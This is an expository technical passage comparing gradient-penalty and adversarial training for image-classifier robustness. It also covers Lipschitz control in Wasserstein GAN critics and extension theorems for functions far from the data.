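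In the earlier ResNet-50 comparison, replacing ReLU with GELU helped gradient-penalty training far more than it helped adversarial training, mainly because gradient-penalty training had failed with ReLU.

The results for Swin-B show how the penalty's effect changes with distance. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent under AutoAttack.

| Largest change per pixel value | Standard | Gradient penalty | Adversarial |
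|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.19 | 77.78 | 77.20 |
| 1/255 | 0.00 | 72.04 | 72.46 |
| 2/255 | 0.00 | 66.20 | 67.38 |
| 4/255 | 0.00 | 51.58 | 56.12 |

Adversarial training led by 0.4 points at 1/255 and by 4.5 points at 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that its lead stayed below 10 points for attacks of up to 32/255. The adversarially trained network might have done better at 1/255 and 2/255 if it had been trained for those distances instead of 4/255.

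Yang and colleagues found a much larger difference at a similar distance. On Restricted ImageNet, adversarial training scored 20 points higher than the gradient penalty against attacks that could change each input value by 0.005, or about 1.3/255. They used a ResNet-50, which normally has ReLU activations. But Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also used a different architecture, started from a pretrained network and chose their own penalty, so activations may not explain the whole improvement.

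High accuracy under attack could be misleading here. An attack that follows gradients makes no progress from a point where the gradient is zero, so h(F) might appear robust even if F is fragile. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made several checks that help to rule this out:

- AutoAttack includes a method that does not use gradients.
- Doubling the number of steps in the gradient-based attacks increased their success by only 0.02%, and adding other kinds of attack increased it by 0.08%.
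- Adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained network left the penalised network with 63.6% accuracy, while the same kind of attack aimed directly at the penalised network lowered it to 54%. If the penalty had mainly hidden the weaknesses from gradient-based attacks, the examples made for the other network could have been expected to do more damage than the direct attack.

The penalty also reduced curvature, although it did not measure curvature directly. On held-out validation images, the average spectral norm of the loss's matrix of second derivatives was around 10⁶ after standard training, 0.79 with the gradient penalty and 0.75 after adversarial training. The average Euclidean norm of the gradient fell from 28.7 to 0.31 with either method. These results support the claim that penalised training tends to find functions that are smooth around the data.

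Two networks with almost the same gradients and curvature at the images can behave differently nearby. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the loss, gradient and curvature of two such networks at points between each of 1,000 validation images and its adversarial example. The gradients grew along the way in both networks, but they grew more in the one trained with the gradient penalty, where the curvature relative to the gradient also rose sharply just outside the image. This network had the lower loss very close to the image and the higher loss further away.

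Another test measured how far the loss departed from a straight line at points between two randomly perturbed copies of an image. The average squared error was about 0.0036 after standard training, 0.000019 with the gradient penalty and 0.000008 after adversarial training. The gradient penalty therefore removed over 99% of the error, but left more than twice as much as adversarial training did.

Even the low curvature at the images does not give a useful guarantee. A change of 4/255 to every ImageNet input value is a Euclidean distance of about 6.1. With the average gradient and curvature reported for the penalised network, the Taylor bound would allow the loss to rise by about 16.5 over that distance (1.9 from the gradient and 14.6 from the curvature), while a classifier that guesses at random among 1,000 classes has a loss of only 6.9. This calculation also assumes that the curvature is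 no higher elsewhere in the ball, but the measurements along the attack direction suggest that it is higher. The network's accuracy under attack is evidence of robustness, but it depends on behaviour that neither the penalty nor the bound guarantees.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also changed the points at which they applied the penalty. Ten more passes through the data, with random noise added to the images, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.7% to 52.0%. For the adversarially trained network, one pass with the penalty applied at adversarial examples raised accuracy from 56.1% to 56.5%, so most of the robustness came from the adversarial training.

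Training can also create robustness without directly limiting the size of the gradient. A different penalty aligned the gradients of the class scores with the edges in each image, where brightness or colour changes abruptly, but let them have any length. A Swin-B trained with this penalty had a clean accuracy of 76.8% and classified 35.0% of the images correctly under attacks of 4/255. A condition at the training images can therefore affect the rest of the ball through the features the network learns, as well as through the slope at the centre.

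On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty again came close to adversarial training, with 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 42.1%. Its clean accuracy was higher, at 77.7% compared with 69.8%. But this adversarially trained network was a weak baseline. The ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues trained with TRADES did better on both measures, although they tested it with a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

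### Between real and generated images

A Wasserstein generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to generate images and another, the critic, to give real images higher scores than generated ones. Classifiers can be robust even if they change quickly between the classes, but the critic must not change this quickly, because the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images is the largest difference in average score that any 1-Lipschitz critic can achieve.

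A penalty applied only at the images would not make this difference meaningful, because a critic that is flat at every image can still rise by any amount between them, which can make the estimated distance too large.

The original Wasserstein GAN limited the critic everywhere by keeping each weight between −c and c. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that this crude limit led to overly simple critics. In critics with 12 layers, the gradients either grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at every value of c they tried. They replaced the limit with the penalty

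λ · (‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)², with λ = 10,

where D is the critic and x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a random real image and a random generated one. The target is 1 because they prove that the best critic has a slope of 1 along the lines that connect certain pairs of real and generated images. These are the pairs in the cheapest way of moving one set of images onto the other. Training uses random pairs instead, so its lines are generally different from those in the proof.

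Drawing new points throughout training makes functions like h(F) much harder to fit, because being flat at a fixed list of points is no longer enough. But the lines still cover very little of a space with thousands of dimensions. Gulrajani and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing the condition everywhere is intractable and say that enforcing it along the lines seems sufficient. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) objects that large regions remain unchecked. Early in training, the generated images may be far from the real ones, so many of the sampled points may be too.

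The penalty can also allow steeper slopes at the very points where it acts, because the critic gains a larger score difference by exceeding the target. Suppose there is only one real image and one generated image, a distance d apart, and the critic has a constant slope s along the line between them. It then maximises

d · s − λ · (s − 1)²,

which gives s = 1 + d/(2λ). With λ = 10, the slope is 1.05 for images a distance of 1 apart and 1.5 for images a distance of 10 apart. Increasing λ reduces the excess but never removes it completely.

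Sapkota and Bhattarai (2021), in *Input Invex Neural Network*, measured such violations in small networks that they trained to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The networks had two inputs and learned two regression tasks and a classification task with two interlocking spirals. The training methods included spectral normalisation and the penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues, though the networks were not GAN critics. The table shows the range of measured constants over three runs.

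| Task | Penalty, weight 1 | Penalty, weight 3 | Spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression 1 | 1.24–1.46 | 1.19–1.23 | 1.00 |
| Regression 2 | 1.19–1.36 | 1.14–1.20 | 0.46–0.49 |
| Spirals | 1.67–1.74 | 1.50–1.67 | 0.79–0.96 |

Every network trained with the penalty exceeded the limit. The regression tasks used grids of 2,500 and 5,625 training points, so large gaps between points are unlikely to explain the excess there. The training loss probably outweighed the penalty, as in the calculation for two images. Networks trained with a version that penalises only slopes above 1 also exceeded the limit in every run, reaching 2.26 on the spirals.

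Spectral normalisation kept the Lipschitz constant at or below 1, apart from a measured value of 1.0001 in one run, but often held slopes well below that limit. Its networks classified about 76% of the spiral points correctly, compared with 97% to 100% for the penalty. On the first regression task, its squared error was 0.091. The penalty's was 0.064 to 0.074 at a weight of 1 and 0.104 to 0.111 at a weight of 3. The stronger penalty brought the constant closer to 1 but also raised slopes that should have been lower.

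Sorting activations can reduce the performance lost to a global Lipschitz constraint. Besides the earlier experiment with a known best difference, *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* reports that networks with constrained weights estimate the Wasserstein distance between complex datasets better with GroupSort than with ReLU.

A guaranteed limit of 1 on the critic's Lipschitz constant also ensures that the critic's score difference never exceeds the Wasserstein distance between the samples. If the constant is actually 1.2, the difference can exceed that distance by up to 20%. If the constant is unknown, the critic's estimate of the distance could be too high or too low.

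Image generation doesn't necessarily require an accurate estimate of the Wasserstein distance. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen architectures on small ImageNet images, using both their method and a standard GAN, and scored the generated images on a standard measure of quality and variety. Of these architectures, 147 reached a score of at least 5 only with their method, 42 reached it with both, and none reached it only with the standard GAN. The penalty clearly helped training, even though it did not guarantee that the critic was 1-Lipschitz.

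Some GANs penalise the scoring network's gradient only at real images. *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes one such penalty, R₁, which is the squared norm of that gradient. If the generator already produces realistic images but the scores still slope there, the generator keeps changing. R₁ flattens the scores at real images so that training can settle. It does not need to control the slope between real and generated images, because the difference in scores does not have to equal a distance.

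### Far from all data

A pointwise penalty may leave a network's behaviour far from the data unchanged. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a negative input at every training point but switches on somewhere far away. Small changes to its weights don't change the training loss or the gradient penalty, so neither affects the neuron while it remains inactive at those points. For example, if all the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, a neuron with output 100 · ReLU(x − 2) can add a slope of 100 beyond x = 2 without affecting the penalty. A global Lipschitz constraint limits the slope there too.

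Robust accuracy does not require a global limit on sensitivity. It depends only on the network's predictions within a fixed distance of the test inputs, so steep changes in its output farther away do not lower robust accuracy, and robust networks can have very large global Lipschitz constants. An image of random noise, for example, may have no correct class, so an attacker would have no correct prediction to change.

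Limiting the slope far from the data need not make the function worse near it, however. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) uses a theorem by McShane and Kirszbraun, which says that a Lipschitz function on part of a space extends to the whole space with the same constant. For a single score g with constant L on a set A, one such extension is

G(x) = the smallest value of g(a) + L · ‖x − a‖ over all a in A

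Suppose g is defined on a set A and has Lipschitz constant at most L there. We can extend g to any point x by taking the smallest value (strictly, the greatest lower bound) of g(a) + L·d(x, a) over all a in A, where d is distance. If x is in A, choosing a = x gives g(x), and the Lipschitz limit ensures that no other choice gives less. Moving x changes each candidate value by at most L times the distance moved, so the smallest value changes by at most that much too.

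The theorem applies only if the limit holds between every two points in A, including points in different balls. Suppose a score is −0.5 within 0.4 of the point 0 and 0.5 within 0.4 of the point 1. It is constant inside each ball, so both local constants are 0, but it has to rise by 1 between 0.4 and 0.6. Its constant over the two balls together is therefore 5, and the smallest global constant of any extension is also 5. The classifier is still robust. If the score can also change inside the balls, the straight line from the earlier example has a global constant of only 1.

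Control outside the balls around the training and test images matters more when a classifier receives a new kind of input. A photograph taken with a different camera or in unusual weather can have a clear correct class and still be far from every training image. A global constraint limits how quickly the scores change around such a photograph, although the network may still misclassify it. The gradient penalty does not guarantee such a limit. The measurements by Yang and colleagues and by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues do not establish how sensitive penalised networks are around such photographs, because their test images come from the same collections as the training images.
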